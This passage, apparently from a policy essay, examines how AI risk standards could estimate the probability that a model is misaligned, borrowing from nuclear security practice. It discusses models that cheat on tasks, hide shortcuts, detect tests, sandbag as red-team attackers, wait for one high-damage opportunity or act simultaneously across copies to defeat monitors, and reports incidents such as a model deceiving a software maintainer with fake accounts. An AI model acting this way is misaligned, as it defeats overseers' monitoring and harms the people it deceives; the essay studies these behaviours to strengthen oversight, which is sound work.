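The procedure could therefore be useful for misalignment, though it would probably produce a much wider distribution than it does for earthquakes. If experts' estimates run from one in 10,000 to one in four, a standard should require the developer to report that range, even if the reviewer would find a single figure more convenient.

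### What could serve as scoring questions

Experts may never find out whether a particular model had a hidden goal, so their accuracy has to be measured on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI milestones that are six to 24 months away. Similarly, before a developer tests its next model, each expert could forecast how often the model will tamper with records in a fixed scenario, or how many serious incidents monitors will confirm in its first six months of use.

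Forecasters have plenty of room to show skill on these questions. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, the rate of attempted attacks fell steeply between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 but rose steeply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A prediction of no change would have been badly wrong both times. In the tournament, by contrast, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of always predicting no change.

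Experts on AI do make errors that such scoring could reveal. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and its superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The researcher who gave the 2% estimate for scheming had wrongly expected companies to find it easy to train away obvious reward hacking before release, and had also expected models that cheat this much to hide it more often than they do. These two errors point in opposite directions, so it would be hard to correct the researcher's prior by simply raising or lowering it.

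If newer models detect tests more often, an expert can forecast test results well by predicting how models behave in tests they detect, which may differ from how they behave in actual use. Forecasting incidents in actual use avoids part of this problem, but scoring those forecasts depends on someone noticing the incidents.

Researchers could use model organisms to test how well experts judge whether a model is misaligned. Experts could receive training records and test results for 40 models, some of them deliberately misaligned, and estimate the probability that each is misaligned. This would test how well they interpret evidence but not their priors, because the researchers decide how many of the 40 to misalign. An expert whose prior probability that ordinary training produces a misaligned model is 1% could perform as well as one whose prior is 0.1%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate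 of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 independently trained models, all known to be aligned.

### Elicited numbers in existing AI risk models

Some AI risk models already use expert estimates. In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published quantitative models of cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. The models divide the risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts estimated how these factors would change with an AI model's benchmark scores. They used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own estimates. SaferAI also had language models act as simulated experts, and combined the estimates by running many random simulations.

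These models include a rate of attempts by people, but no term for an AI model that acts against its developer. The experts consulted for them could draw on records of past cyberattacks and on benchmark scores that at least measure the relevant skill. Experts estimating propensity would have no such records, and the scores available to them would be less trustworthy.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* covers a wider range of hazards, including those arising from the AI system itself. Assessors build scenarios that lead from the system's characteristics to harm, then judge how likely and how severe each one is. A scenario can include deception or sabotage, but its likelihood band combines the chance that the model makes an attempt with the chance that the attempt succeeds. If better monitoring halved the success rate, assessors would have to judge the whole scenario again, because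 they would have no separate estimate of propensity to reuse.

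## Leaving the term out or assuming the worst

If experts' estimates of misalignment range from one in 10,000 to one in four, a developer may prefer not to estimate propensity at all. The nuclear industry has long done this with sabotage and terrorism. Analysts leave both out of the reactor risk assessment, and security planners start by assuming that an attack is under way.

### Outside the risk model but inside the regulations

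The ASME/ANS standard for probabilistic risk assessment of reactors covers equipment failures, floods, fires, earthquakes, high winds and other hazards. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024), the latest edition explicitly excludes only accidents that result from deliberate threats to security, such as sabotage and terrorism. A risk assessment can therefore meet the standard without estimating how often people try to attack the plant.

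The plant's owner still has to be ready for an attack. Since 1979, NRC regulations have contained a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained people who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to target. They may come in several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have active help from inside the plant. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks.

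The number of attackers is secret, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat*, a 2007 rule, explains how the agency chose it. Analysts looked at the sizes of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on protected facilities. The agency needed this evidence about what attackers can do, but did not need to know how often they would try.

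The agency bases the design basis threat on tactics that adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, rather than on the worst attack anyone can imagine, because imagined attacks have no limit. It also declined to make plants defend themselves against aircraft, because that would take military weapons, which it considered the government's responsibility. Plants only have to limit the damage from a crash. An AI developer that claims to have assumed the worst should similarly state where its assumption stops and who is responsible for anything beyond it.

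The regulations also address propensity, but without quantifying it. Owners must check that employees are trustworthy before giving them unescorted access, and the design basis threat still includes attackers with inside help. A standard for AI could likewise require alignment training and audits, with risk estimated as if both had failed.

### Measuring the defense

Once analysts assume an attack, they can calculate conditional risk, which depends on how well the defense works and how much harm a successful attack would do. Huning and Harrison (2021), in *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, give the usual formula for the defense:

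effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means the guards detect the attackers and reach them before they finish, and neutralization means the guards then defeat them. If the probabilities are 90% and 95%, the defense is 85.5% effective, so an attack has a 14.5% chance of success.

For an AI model, interruption would mean that a monitor flags an attempt early enough for someone to act, and neutralization would mean that the response prevents the harm. A developer could estimate both by instructing a model to sabotage simulated work and counting how often the safeguards stop it. If a successful attempt costs $50 million and each attempt has a 14.5% chance of success, the conditional risk is $7.25 million per attempt. The developer can't convert this into an annual loss without knowing how often the model makes attempts.

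Nuclear plants get their numbers from mock attacks and computer simulations. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC has inspected plants with force-on-force exercises since 1991 and increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three after September 11, 2001. At that pace, live exercises alone would take decades to produce a useful sample.

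A proposal from Sandia National Laboratories relies mainly on simulations. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, describe a pilot study at the Monticello plant in which contractors simulated each attack 250 times, or until they had reached a set level of confidence. The simulation includes the chance that the guards fail to detect the attackers, so a single formula gives the effectiveness:

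effectiveness ≈ (wins / tests) × (1 − 1 / (2√tests))

Even 250 wins in 250 runs would give only 96.8%. Pickrell and colleagues want the NRC to set a minimum, above which owners could change their security plans without extensive review. Owners now cannot make changes that reduce a plan's effectiveness, so a voluntary improvement becomes a permanent obligation. The pilot did not address how likely an attack was.

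For sites with fewer than 33 results, the proposal estimates neutralization as (wins + 0.5) / (tests + 1) and multiplies the result by a separate probability of detection. Before the adjustment for detection, the estimate would fall from 98.5% for 32 wins out of 32 to 91.3% for 33 simulated wins out of 33, because a different formula applies from 33 results onward. Ten wins out of ten would give 95.5%, although ten trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 26% at 95% confidence. Measuring the defense therefore doesn't avoid the problem of small samples.

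Another weakness of simulations is that every run shares the same assumptions. Huning and Harrison note that the International Atomic Energy Agency warns in its guidance against relying on simulations alone. But in April 2026, the NRC approved plans to stop leading live exercises by 2028 and let plant owners run them while its staff observe. It will also drop labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" from the results, which an official told Nuclear News would help both sides concentrate on learning. That may be true, but someone has to record the wins for a formula that counts them, preferably someone other than the owner.

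The same pressure to reduce costs is affecting the wider security rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would cut tactical drills from four a year to two. It would also replace "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance", which the agency considers equivalent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection to save money. Assuming that an attack will happen removes the dispute over how likely it is, but people can still disagree about how strong the defense has to be and who should test it.

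### The dispute over attack likelihood

*Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (National Research Council, 2006) assesses how much damage various terrorist attacks could do, without estimating how likely they are. It argues that analysts can quantify the risk of industrial accidents because they have enough experience of them, but that the probability of a terrorist attack depends on "impossible-to-quantify factors" such as motivation and expertise, and no one can list every possible attack. Some experts disagree and think the likelihood of an attack could be expressed as a number.

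Ten years later, another National Academies committee knowingly departed from that position. It argued that intelligence and security experts could estimate the likelihood of attacks through formal elicitation. Analysts could then use event trees, which branch at each point where an attack could go differently, to trace what attackers and defenders might do. The committee accepted that the scenarios would be incomplete and the estimates subjective and very uncertain, but it thought this approach would still be more rigorous and transparent than relying on a design basis threat alone.

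The Electric Power Research Institute had already shown how an estimate might start. It assumed that large-scale terrorist attacks in the United States happen less than once a year, that many of the possible targets are not nuclear plants, and that an attack on a nuclear plant would hit only one of the 103 reactors then operating. Even if every large attack were on a reactor, a given reactor would face less than one attack every 103 years on average. This is a loose upper limit, and it relies on national experience with terrorism. There is no close equivalent to that experience for AI misconduct.

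A common objection is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to defenses. Suppose a model makes 100 sabotage attempts a year, half by planting bugs and half by altering test results, and 20% of each kind succeed. A new monitor reduces the success rate for planted bugs to 2%. An analyst who assumes the model will keep making the same attempts would expect successes to fall from 20 a year to 11. But if the model switches all 100 attempts to altering test results, 20 will still succeed.

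The 2016 committee's answer was to treat each estimate as a snapshot of current threats and defenses, and to revise it whenever the defenses change. This works if analysts can predict the response to those changes. If a model hides its intentions, analysts may discover its response only after it has switched methods.

Huning and Harrison were more pessimistic, judging it unlikely that anyone would produce attack frequencies with an acceptable level of uncertainty. Analysts can estimate component failures from records and earthquakes from regional history, but attacks on plants are too rare for either method. People also learn from earlier attacks and avoid repeating them.

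Part of this disagreement is about how the estimates would be used. Huning and Harrison asked whether estimates of attack frequency could be good enough to replace the design basis threat. The 2016 committee wanted to use estimates alongside it, and thought they would be most useful for comparing options that the same experts had assessed under similar assumptions. A shared error in the attack rate matters less in a comparison, because it may affect both options equally. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise concludes that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. A developer could similarly have better grounds for ranking two ways of deploying a model by safety than for estimating the risk of either.

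The 2016 committee also compared security risk assessment to reactor safety analysis in the early 1970s, when critics thought the probabilities of accidents were too small and uncertain to estimate. Safety analysis improved greatly over the next four decades, but the comparison looks optimistic so far. Reactors produced failure records as they operated, whereas only 26 of about 140,000 entries in a large terrorism database mentioned commercial nuclear facilities. The 2024 PRA standard still excludes attacks, and the Sandia proposal leaves out their likelihood.

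### Is AI misconduct more like error or malice?

Nuclear analysts do quantify some human behavior. They use human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators will fail to do what they should, and the PRA standard sets requirements for this analysis. They typically start with a basic error rate and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure, stress and training. If operators get a step wrong once in 1,000 attempts, and time pressure makes an error ten times as likely, the analyst would use one in 100 for a step done under time pressure.

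| | Operator error | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Often enough to estimate a rate | Too rarely for a reliable rate |
| Whether the person adapts to get around safeguards | No | Yes |
| How nuclear regulation treats it | Analysts include it in the PRA | Plants defend against a specified threat |
| Closest AI behavior | Cheating to finish a task | Strategic deception |

Cheating to finish a task belongs in the propensity term because it is not an honest error. But it resembles operator error statistically, because it recurs and depends on conditions that evaluators can vary. The UK AI Security Institute's regression, which estimated how much a goal conflict or an instruction changed the odds of misconduct, works much like the adjustments in human reliability analysis. A model that cheats on one coding task in 50 gives evaluators plenty of cases to count. Strategic deception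 is closer to sabotage, because a model that waits for a good opportunity may leave evaluators with no cases to count.

Some cases fall between the two. Claude Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer was deceptive, but the model may only have been trying to finish its task. Similarly, a plant worker who skips an inspection step to finish a shift on time breaks a rule deliberately without wanting to damage the plant. The PRA standard excludes security threats, but that exclusion would not obviously cover this worker.

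For a propensity term, whether the behavior responds to safeguards matters more than whether it is deliberate. Evaluators could test this by keeping the task the same and changing only how closely people appear to be watching. If a model cheats much less when it expects a review, its behavior is strategic and a fixed rate would be misleading. If its behavior doesn't change, a rate is easier to defend, though a strategic model might behave the same way in both conditions because it suspects a test.

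A behavior can also move from one category to the other, as when Google's accidental penalty led a model to hide a larger share of its shortcuts. A developer that had been estimating how often the model cheated openly would then have to reconsider its method as well as its estimate.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

An AI developer has some major advantages over a plant owner. It trains the model, so it can influence the model's motives, while a plant owner can't influence a terrorist group's. It can also put the model in the same situation thousands of times. Huning and Harrison's point that attackers learn from previous attacks doesn't apply to a model that starts each test with no memory of the last one. Later models might learn about the tests from descriptions in their training data, but evaluators can write new ones.

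These advantages make it easier to estimate how often a model cheats than how often terrorists attack, but they help less with a strategic model that recognizes tests.

A misaligned model also resembles a nuclear plant employee more than an outside attacker. Trusted insiders carried out or helped with most known attempts to sabotage nuclear power plants, according to the 2023 National Academies report. Insiders can already pass many layers of security, they may know where the weaknesses are, and organizations tend not to suspect them until it is too late. A model that writes a developer's code and runs its experiments has similar access.

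The comparison with an employee fails when the developer runs many copies of a model. One disloyal guard does not imply that the others are disloyal, but the copies share the same disposition. If one copy monitors another, both might be misaligned. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts by a different model could catch none by its own copies, so the developer would have to account for this when measuring interruption.

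Shared dispositions also make timing important. Suppose 1,000 copies each make one attempt, and the safeguards catch and stop 99% of attempts. If the attempts come one after another and the developer withdraws every copy after the first catch, the average number of successes is about 0.01. If all the copies act at once, the average is 10. A design basis threat for AI would therefore need to specify how many copies act together, as well as their abilities, their access and what they know about the safeguards.

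### What exclusion leaves out

Leaving propensity out of a risk model is simple and can be honest, provided that nobody mistakes the result for the total risk. Suppose a developer's model includes only unintentional errors, which cost an average of $5 million a year. If sabotage would cost another $100 million a year, the reported figure omits 95% of the total. A reviewer couldn't tell from the model whether the missing part was that large or close to zero.

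Even in the nuclear industry, the omitted risk may not be small. The 2016 committee discussed estimates by Hirschberg and colleagues that suggest the threat of terrorism to nuclear and hydroelectric plants is too large, compared with accidents, to neglect. The exclusion is tolerable in the nuclear industry because separate security rules require a defense. AI has no established equivalent of the design basis threat, so a standard that copied only the exclusion could leave sabotage with no required treatment.

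### What assuming the worst costs

A developer could keep sabotage in the risk model by setting the propensity to 1, but this isn't necessarily the most pessimistic assumption, because the damage also depends on the AI model's strategy. If monitors again have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, an AI model that tries on every task will succeed nine times on average before it is caught and the developer withdraws it. At $1 million per success, that is $9 million of damage. An AI model that waits for a single opportunity to cause $1 billion of damage has a 90% chance of success, for an expected loss of $900 million.

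Conditional risk, the risk given an attempt, also stays the same when alignment improves, even if a developer reduces the chance that its model is misaligned from 5% to 0.5%. If a standard used only that figure, the developer would have a reason to spend money on monitoring even where better training would do more good. Huning and Harrison describe a similar problem at nuclear plants, where the lack of attack frequencies makes it difficult to weigh spending on security against spending on other kinds of safety.

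The approach works best when even a successful attempt could do little harm. The NRC's June proposal would exempt reactor owners from most physical security requirements if they could show that the design basis attackers could not cause a large radioactive release, even if no guards or operators intervened. Owners who needed active measures to prevent such a release would have to keep them. Similarly, a developer could skip estimating propensity for a model that only summarizes public documents in an isolated system, but not for one that can change the code of its own monitors.

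Assuming the worst is hardest when a model is more capable than its safeguards were designed to handle. In a nuclear exercise, people with suitable training can play the attackers, but testing safeguards on a highly capable model requires an attacker at least as capable, and often the only candidate is the model itself. If the model deliberately performs badly as the attacker, the developer will overestimate how well the safeguards work. Using an older, less capable model could cause the same error.

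The design basis threat avoids part of this problem by leaving some attacks to the military, but an AI developer may have nobody to take over when a model is too capable for the developer's safeguards. If the developer can't show that its safeguards would stop an attempt, it has to assume the attempt succeeds, and the risk given an attempt becomes the full harm. The developer can then restrict the model's access until the possible harm is acceptable, or argue that an attempt is unlikely, which requires the propensity estimate it was trying to avoid.

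## Writing a requirement for the propensity term

A standard would have to specify how a developer may treat the propensity term. That choice can decide whether a model passes, even if nobody disputes the rest of the risk model.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose the developer in Case B has to keep harmful events to 0.01 a year. If its model is misaligned, it will make about 100,000 attempts a year to tamper with safety research. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, that is 10 harmful events a year.

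| Treatment | Probability that the model is misaligned | Expected harmful events per year | Against a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the term | Not stated | 0 | Passes |
| Assume misalignment | 100% | 10 | 1,000 times too high |
| Use the estimate after a clean audit | 1.2% | 0.12 | 12 times too high |
| Use a range from experts | 0.1% to 10% | 0.01 to 1 | Just passes at the low end, 100 times too high at the high end |

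The model is the same in every row. To pass with the term included, the developer would have to show that the probability of misalignment is at most 0.1%, the optimistic end of the experts' range.

The figure of 10 events assumes that attempts succeed independently, each with the same one in 10,000 chance, and that nobody stops the model. Without independence, the same average could describe a very different risk. If there were instead a one in 10,000 chance that a monitoring flaw let every attempt through, the average would still be 10, but it would come from a small chance of 100,000 harmful events.

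The second assumption, that nobody stops the model, affects the average itself. The safeguard in the original example has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the model is permanently withdrawn after the first catch. On average, a misaligned model would then make ten attempts and cause 0.001 harmful events in total, so every row of the table would pass, including the one that assumes misalignment. A 1% chance of catching each attempt would be just enough for them all to pass.

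This works only if the developer reacts quickly. The model makes about 270 attempts a day, so if staff take a week to act on an alert, it will make another 1,900 attempts and cause about 0.19 harmful events on average. To stay within the limit even if the model is misaligned, the developer would have to withdraw it within about eight hours of first catching an attempt.

The result changes again if the model is patient and makes only one attempt in the year, at a moment when it has a 50% chance of success. There is no earlier attempt to catch, so the expected number of harmful events is half the probability of misalignment. The model passes if that probability is 1.2%, which gives 0.006 events, but fails if it is 10%, which gives 0.05. Whether the patient model passes therefore still depends on the prior, which a good monitor and a fast response make almost irrelevant for the careless model.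 A single rule for both would probably be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

### What current rules require

No current rule specifies which treatment to use. The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This chapter covers the most advanced models, and developers that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model and evaluate the model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

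In the Code, "propensities" has a broader meaning than it would in a risk model. The Code's list includes misalignment with human intent, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives hallucination as its example of a propensity. A single figure for propensity in this sense would combine unintentional errors with sabotage.

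Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can do so in words. The Code's examples range from a rating such as "moderate" to a matrix that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Anthropic's "very low" would probably be an acceptable format.

Propensity becomes optional when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For loss of control, the Code requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, to which developers may add propensities. If retraining made a model ten times as likely to attempt sabotage but no more capable, it could remain in the same tier. The Code partly compensates for this by making a material change in propensities a reason for a developer to reassess its whole safety framework. It also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the accuracy of similar past assessments,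 but doesn't specify its size.

The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but does not give a method for estimating propensity. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called the chapter a possible starting point for global standards and suggested reviewing it about every two years, which would put the first review in 2027. Developers also have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

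California's law is binding but requires less analysis. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The routes to harm it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

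As in the EU, the thresholds in a developer's framework concern capabilities. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. None of these provisions requires the developer to give a probability.

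The law could eventually produce some of the missing failure records. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state will publish anonymized annual summaries. But the deception provision is narrow and probably wouldn't cover a case like Claude Mythos 5's creation of fake accounts, which deceived an outside software maintainer, not Anthropic. Calculating a rate from the incident count would also require knowing how many tasks gave models an opportunity to misbehave.

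The federal government so far has only a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The accord calls for internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

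*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. The task force took its first action in response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

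The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and prevent unexpected access to computer systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet that description by counting incidents, without estimating how likely its model is to cause one. The companies could still include a propensity requirement in the January standards, which would give their auditors something specific to check.

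### Draft rules for three types of behavior

The following wording is illustrative and does not come from any existing standard. It has a separate rule for each type of behavior because a method that works for frequent cheating may be useless for a model that waits for an opportunity to commit sabotage.

1. **Measured rates.** For misconduct that is frequent and observable, the developer shall report the rate per task, its 95% upper limit and the population of tasks it describes. The developer shall use the upper limit in the risk model.
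2. **Bounding values.** For misconduct that may appear only in certain contexts, the developer shall list the conditions that could trigger it and estimate how often each one arises in use. The developer shall assume that the model acts every time a condition arises, unless tests under that condition support a lower rate.
3. **Conditional analysis.** For strategic deception, the developer shall calculate the expected harm if the model is misaligned and chooses its attempts to do the most damage. The developer shall report the probability of misalignment separately, with its range and source, along with the highest probability that would keep the risk within the limit.

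Cheating on coding tasks would normally come under the rule for measured rates. If a model cheats on 200 of 10,000 independent tasks, its rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 2.25%, so using the upper limit makes little difference. If it cheats on two of them, the rate is 0.02% but the upper limit is about 0.063%, more than three times as high. Running more tests can narrow that gap, so the rule gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

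The model organism that added flaws to code only after repeated use of the same memory file illustrates the use of bounding values. Suppose 10,000 of the developer's 10 million tasks a year involve a memory file used in this way. If the model tried to tamper with the code in all of them, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, there would be one harmful event a year, 100 times the limit. The developer could then run 300 varied tests with a memory file. If it found no tampering and could show that the model took the tests for real work, the upper bound on the rate of attempts would fall to 1%, and the expected number of harmful events to 0.01 a year. It could also stop its staff from using memory files this way.

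The developer would also need an entry for conditions that nobody has thought of, like Kaplan and Garrick's, and no test can supply a value for it. For the condition "nobody is testing me", the bounding value would be close to one attempt per task, and tests could not justify lowering it. Both cases fit better under the rule for conditional analysis.

Under that rule, the reviewer would see two numbers instead of their product. For the patient model, the expected harm given misalignment is 0.5 events, so the risk stays within the limit only if the probability of misalignment is at most 2%. The developer estimates 1.2%, but the experts' range extends to 10%, so the evidence doesn't show that the probability is low enough. A reviewer who doubts the 1.2% can object on that ground without proposing another figure.

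The developer could respond by improving its safeguards instead of arguing about the prior. If it reduced the patient model's chance of success from 50% to 5%, the highest acceptable probability of misalignment would rise from 2% to 20%. The experts' whole range would then be below that limit, so their disagreement would no longer affect the verdict.

Conditional analysis should be the default, because a developer may prefer to classify everything as frequent misconduct, since measured rates usually give the lowest figures. The developer could move a behavior to the rule for measured rates by showing, in tests that the model mistakes for real work, that the behavior happens about as often whether or not people appear to be watching. Some behavior may need both a measured rate and conditional analysis. For example, evaluators can measure how often attacks like Mythos 5's on the software maintainer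 occur, but the developer should still analyze what a model that deceives people in this way could do.

### Three grades for a measured rate

A standard could require more rigor where a model could do more harm, as the nuclear standard does with its capability categories. The Code of Practice already describes what rigor means for an evaluation. The results should be accurate within the test (internal validity) and a reasonable guide to behavior outside it (external validity), and other people should be able to reproduce them. The table, which is also only an illustration, turns these qualities into three grades for the rule on measured rates.

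| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tasks | A similar model, on scenarios that evaluators fixed in advance | The released version, on a random sample of past work | The released version with its actual tools and permissions, plus monitoring of current work |
| Counting | Each scenario counts once, however often evaluators run it | Evaluators estimate how far similar tasks share a result | As in Grade 2, and an outside statistician checks the estimate |
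| Errors by the judge | Error rates from an earlier test | Error rates from a sample of this test's transcripts | People also read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the others |
| Test awareness | A stated, pessimistic assumption | Estimates from two methods, using the less favorable one | As in Grade 2, and evaluators edit the evidence that the model sees to check whether its behavior changes |
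| Reproduction | An outsider can follow the documentation | Outside reviewers rerun some of the tests | Outside reviewers also write tests of their own |

Grade 1 might be enough for a model that summarizes public documents in an isolated system. A model that writes production code would need Grade 2, and one that can change its own monitors would need Grade 3.

Extra rigor can also benefit the developer. Suppose it has 10,000 runs with no misconduct, and the model mistakes half of all tests for real work. If the runs cover only 100 scenarios, Grade 1 gives an upper limit of 6%. If they are 10,000 independent tasks from past work, Grade 2 gives a limit of 0.06%, which is 100 times lower for the same number of runs.

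Reviewers would need access to many transcripts. The Code of Practice requires developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and more random samples on request. Five samples may be enough to show what a test looks like, but they are far too few to check a rate. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is a 90% chance that five random samples contain no misconduct.

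### When a reviewer should reject a number

Some flaws have simple corrections. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs, for example, the reviewer can adjust the rate. Rejection is more appropriate when nobody can tell how far wrong the number is. A reviewer should normally reject a propensity figure after finding any of the following:

- The evaluators changed their scenarios after seeing results and kept no record of the drafts they discarded.
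- The developer reports an upper limit from clean tests but can't show that the model took any minimum share of them for real work.
- The estimate relies on the model's written reasoning, and training penalized what the model wrote there, even by accident.
- The tested model was a different version or had narrower permissions, and the developer has no evidence about how much this matters.
- The probability of misalignment has no recorded source, or comes from one expert whom the developer picked out of a wide range.
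- The audit's detection rate comes from older, weaker models with planted traits, and the developer makes no allowance for the difference.
- The probability that an attempt succeeds comes from careless attempts, but the propensity term covers careful ones.

The last finding may not require a new estimate of propensity. If the success rate is wrong, the reviewer can reject the product and keep the propensity figure. This is another reason to report the factors separately.

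Before holding up a release, the reviewer should also check whether the disputed figure affects the decision. Suppose the safeguards cap the patient model's chance of success at 5%. A reviewer who rejected the 1.2% could replace it with 10%, the top of the experts' range. The expected number of harmful events would then be 0.005, still within the limit. The developer would have to correct its documentation, but the model could pass in the meantime.

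A rejected propensity figure should never be treated as zero. If a developer could drop the term whenever its evidence was poor, poor evidence would produce the lowest risk estimate. The developer should have to use a bounding value until it has a better figure, and if the resulting risk is above the limit, it should restrict the model's access.

### False precision and gaming

One objection to these rules is that any number will look more reliable than it is. The 1.2% after a clean audit depends on a prior from expert judgment and a detection rate from planted cases, but a board member who sees only "1.2%" could reasonably take it for a measurement.

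The objection is a good reason to ban single figures, but not estimates with ranges. A developer could report "about 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%, mostly from expert judgment", which is no more precise than the evidence. Even if the developer reported no number, releasing the patient model under a limit of 0.01 would imply a judgment that the probability is at most 2%.

The objection that developers could game the requirement is harder to answer. Developers would know the limit before they calculated the risk, and many of the inputs involve judgment. If the result is the product of five inputs, lowering each by 37% reduces the result about tenfold. A reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time may find none of the changes unreasonable.

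The requirement would be harder to game if the methods and scenarios were fixed before testing and an outside auditor chose the most disputed inputs. Recording the values in writing would also help. If a developer's assumed detection rate rose from 60% to 80% just as a more worrying model needed approval, a later reviewer could see the change and ask why. These measures wouldn't stop a determined developer, especially one that also chose and paid the auditor.

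California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might deter the worst cases, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It could also lead cautious lawyers to advise developers against giving numbers, because a figure of 0.1% is easier to prove false than a rating of "very low". A standard that required numbers would remove the option to leave them out.

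### What words can and can't do

Defenders of verbal ratings can argue that words suit the evidence better than numbers. When a claim rests on a mix of test results, experience and reasoning about how training works, "unlikely" may be an honest summary, and the reasons behind it matter more than any figure. Anthropic's August report shows that a developer can make a detailed, reviewable argument with hardly any probabilities.

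A reviewer can't check an undefined rating against later events or add it to other ratings. Suppose a developer rates the annual probability of harm as "very low" for each of eight pathways. If "very low" means at most 0.1%, the total is at most 0.8%. If it means at most 1%, the total could be as high as 8%. Two reviewers reading the same ratings could therefore disagree tenfold about the maximum total without noticing.

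Defining each word as a range would solve much of this problem, and the Code of Practice already allows it. The ranges would have to be fairly narrow. If "low" covered 0.1% to 10%, a model's risk could grow 50-fold without changing its rating. Even with narrow ranges, several risks near the top of one range can add up to a total in the next, so the developer should add the numbers and convert only the total into a word. The written reasons would still be necessary, because a reviewer can't tell from a range such as "0.1% to 1%" whether it came from 3,000 tests or a guess.

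### When a cautious bound misleads

A pessimistic bounding value is safe for comparing one model with a limit, because an error will at worst lead the developer to restrict an acceptable model. It causes a problem when the developer is comparing two options, because pessimism about one favors the other.

Suppose the developer is deciding whether its new model should take over security reviews from an older tool. The tool misses flaws that lead to 0.2 harmful events a year. The new model would catch those flaws, but if it is misaligned, it will cause 10 harmful events a year. If the developer uses a bounding value of 10% for the probability of misalignment, the model's expected harm is one event a year, which makes it look five times as dangerous as the tool. With the best estimate of 1.2%, the expected harm is 0.12 events a year, which makes the model the safer choice. A developer that used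 the bound would keep the tool and might think this was the cautious decision.

The developer should find the probability at which the ranking changes, because a comparison that relies only on best estimates could be wrong if they are. Here that probability is 2%, since 2% of 10 events is 0.2. The experts' range spans 2%, so the evidence doesn't show which option is safer. The developer might do better to run both on the same code for a while, with the new model unable to change anything.

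Pessimistic assumptions can also compound within a single estimate. If a developer overestimates the propensity, the success rate and the harm by a factor of ten each, the result is 1,000 times too high, even before adding the safety margin that the Code of Practice requires. Almost any capable model would then fail, and reviewers might start to grant exceptions routinely. To reduce this risk, a standard could require the developer to list every pessimistic assumption and show the result with each one replaced by a best estimate. It could also restrict bounding values to comparisons with a limit, and require ranges when the estimate is used to choose between two options.
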